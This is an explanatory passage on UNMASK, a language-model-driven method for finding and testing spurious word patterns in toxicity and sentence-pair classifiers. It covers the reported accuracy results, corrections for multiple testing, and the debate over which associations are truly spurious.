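1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests superficial patterns that might correlate with a label. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking for any word from a list of religious terms.
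2. Other steps repair faulty programs and merge duplicates.
3. The remaining programs run on the training texts. A pattern survives if its link to a label is statistically significant, if the odds of that label are at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, and if both results hold again on texts set aside for the purpose.
4. The classifier must predict the linked label more often when the pattern is present, even in texts where that label is wrong.
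5. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

The developers tested it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for eight identities. The language model suggested 1,695 patterns, of which 223 remained after the repairs and merging. The developers kept the ten with the best scores. Six of these contained identity terms and together covered six of the eight identities, although the search never used the identity labels. Other patterns included frequent use of "you". The top ten single words by PMI were all insults and covered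 none of the identities. Removing the patterns lowered the toxicity scores from BERT and RoBERTa classifiers by 24 to 67 points on average. These figures are upper limits for each pattern, because an edit often removed several patterns at once.

The developers then used the patterns to form balanced groups of comments and retrained the last layer of each classifier on them. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups (toxic and harmless comments for each identity). The results for BERT were:

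| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Top single words by PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words with statistical filtering | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8% | 91.0% |

For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study that used people's identity labels to form the groups reached 70.1%, so the automatic search did about as well without them. With a different training method, however, the groups from single words gave higher worst-group accuracy than those from *UNMASK* (69.3% against 66.0%), because the *UNMASK* groups made the classifier miss more abuse aimed at the identities.

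The edited texts also show that a correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it. In a collection of sentence pairs, ten patterns passed the statistical filters. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa only six, although both models had trained on the same data. The edits did not confirm that either model used the pattern with the strongest correlation, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, but this result is uncertain because it rests on only 27 edited examples.

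To test for bias shift, the developer could run the search on the edited training texts and then test the patterns it finds on classifiers trained with and without the substitution. Nobody appears to have tried this. The method missed two identities, "male" and "female", which is a concern because their words are common in ordinary comments, as "being" and "person" are. The search also depends on which patterns the language model suggests, and it can only find those that fit into a short program. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a full run of the search and the edits on the sentence pairs cost less than $10 in language model fees.

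### Chance findings among thousands of words

If a developer tests 28,000 unrelated words and accepts a 1% risk of a false positive for each, about 280 will look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. A word then needs a z of about 5 to be flagged. The rare replacement, with a z of 21, would be flagged, but the common one, with a z of 2.2, would not.

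This correction makes even one false finding unlikely, but it misses weak associations. *UNMASK* uses the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. With a limit of 5%, a list of 100 suspects would contain about five false ones on average. That may be acceptable if the developer will check every suspect with edited texts anyway.

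Searching for changes in the classifier's scores has the same problem. Suppose retraining alone moves a typical word's score up or down by about 0.05 (one standard deviation). Among 28,000 words, the largest rise by chance would be around 0.2. A rise of 0.15 in the score for "being" would then be hard to distinguish from chance, although it would stand out in a test of three words. Averaging ten pairs of training runs would reduce the largest chance rise to about 0.07.

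It therefore makes sense to test the replacement terms separately first, with a threshold suited to a short list, and then search the rest of the vocabulary with a stricter one. In the wider search, the thousands of words that the substitution did not affect can serve as controls. The developer can also use half of the training runs to identify candidate words and the other half to confirm them.

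### Deciding which associations are unjustified

None of these statistics shows whether an association is wrong. Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" were the pattern with the largest effect on CivilComments. *UNMASK* lists them as spurious along with the religious and racial terms, but most people would want a toxicity classifier to give "idiot" some weight.

Gardner and colleagues would defend the listing because they consider every correlation between a single word and a label spurious in a task that requires understanding language. Context can always change a word's meaning. For example, "I felt like an idiot" doesn't insult anyone but the speaker. Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that readers need default meanings when the context is incomplete, and that a system without them would lose useful knowledge. If a moderator has only a short comment and no thread, "idiot" is reasonable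 evidence of an insult.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, offers a more practical criterion: a word's link to a label is spurious if changing the word would not change the correct label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" leaves the sentiment positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews, but only the link with "pizza" is spurious. By this criterion, a link between "being" and toxicity is spurious, since replacing "being" with "person" would not make an abusive comment acceptable, whereas replacing "idiot" with "colleague" often would.

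A classifier may still need a word whose z is zero. In one of Eisenstein's examples, "is" and "isn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so neither correlates with the label, but swapping them reverses the meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

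Someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether changing a word would change the label. A search for bias shift leaves fewer words to judge, because it lists only those whose associations grew after the substitution. "Idiot" would probably score high both before and after, so it would not be listed. But an association can also grow for a good reason. If the substitution replaces "hate" with "state", the classifier may learn to give more weight to "despise", and a developer who treated that as a new bias would remove one of the best remaining signs of abuse.
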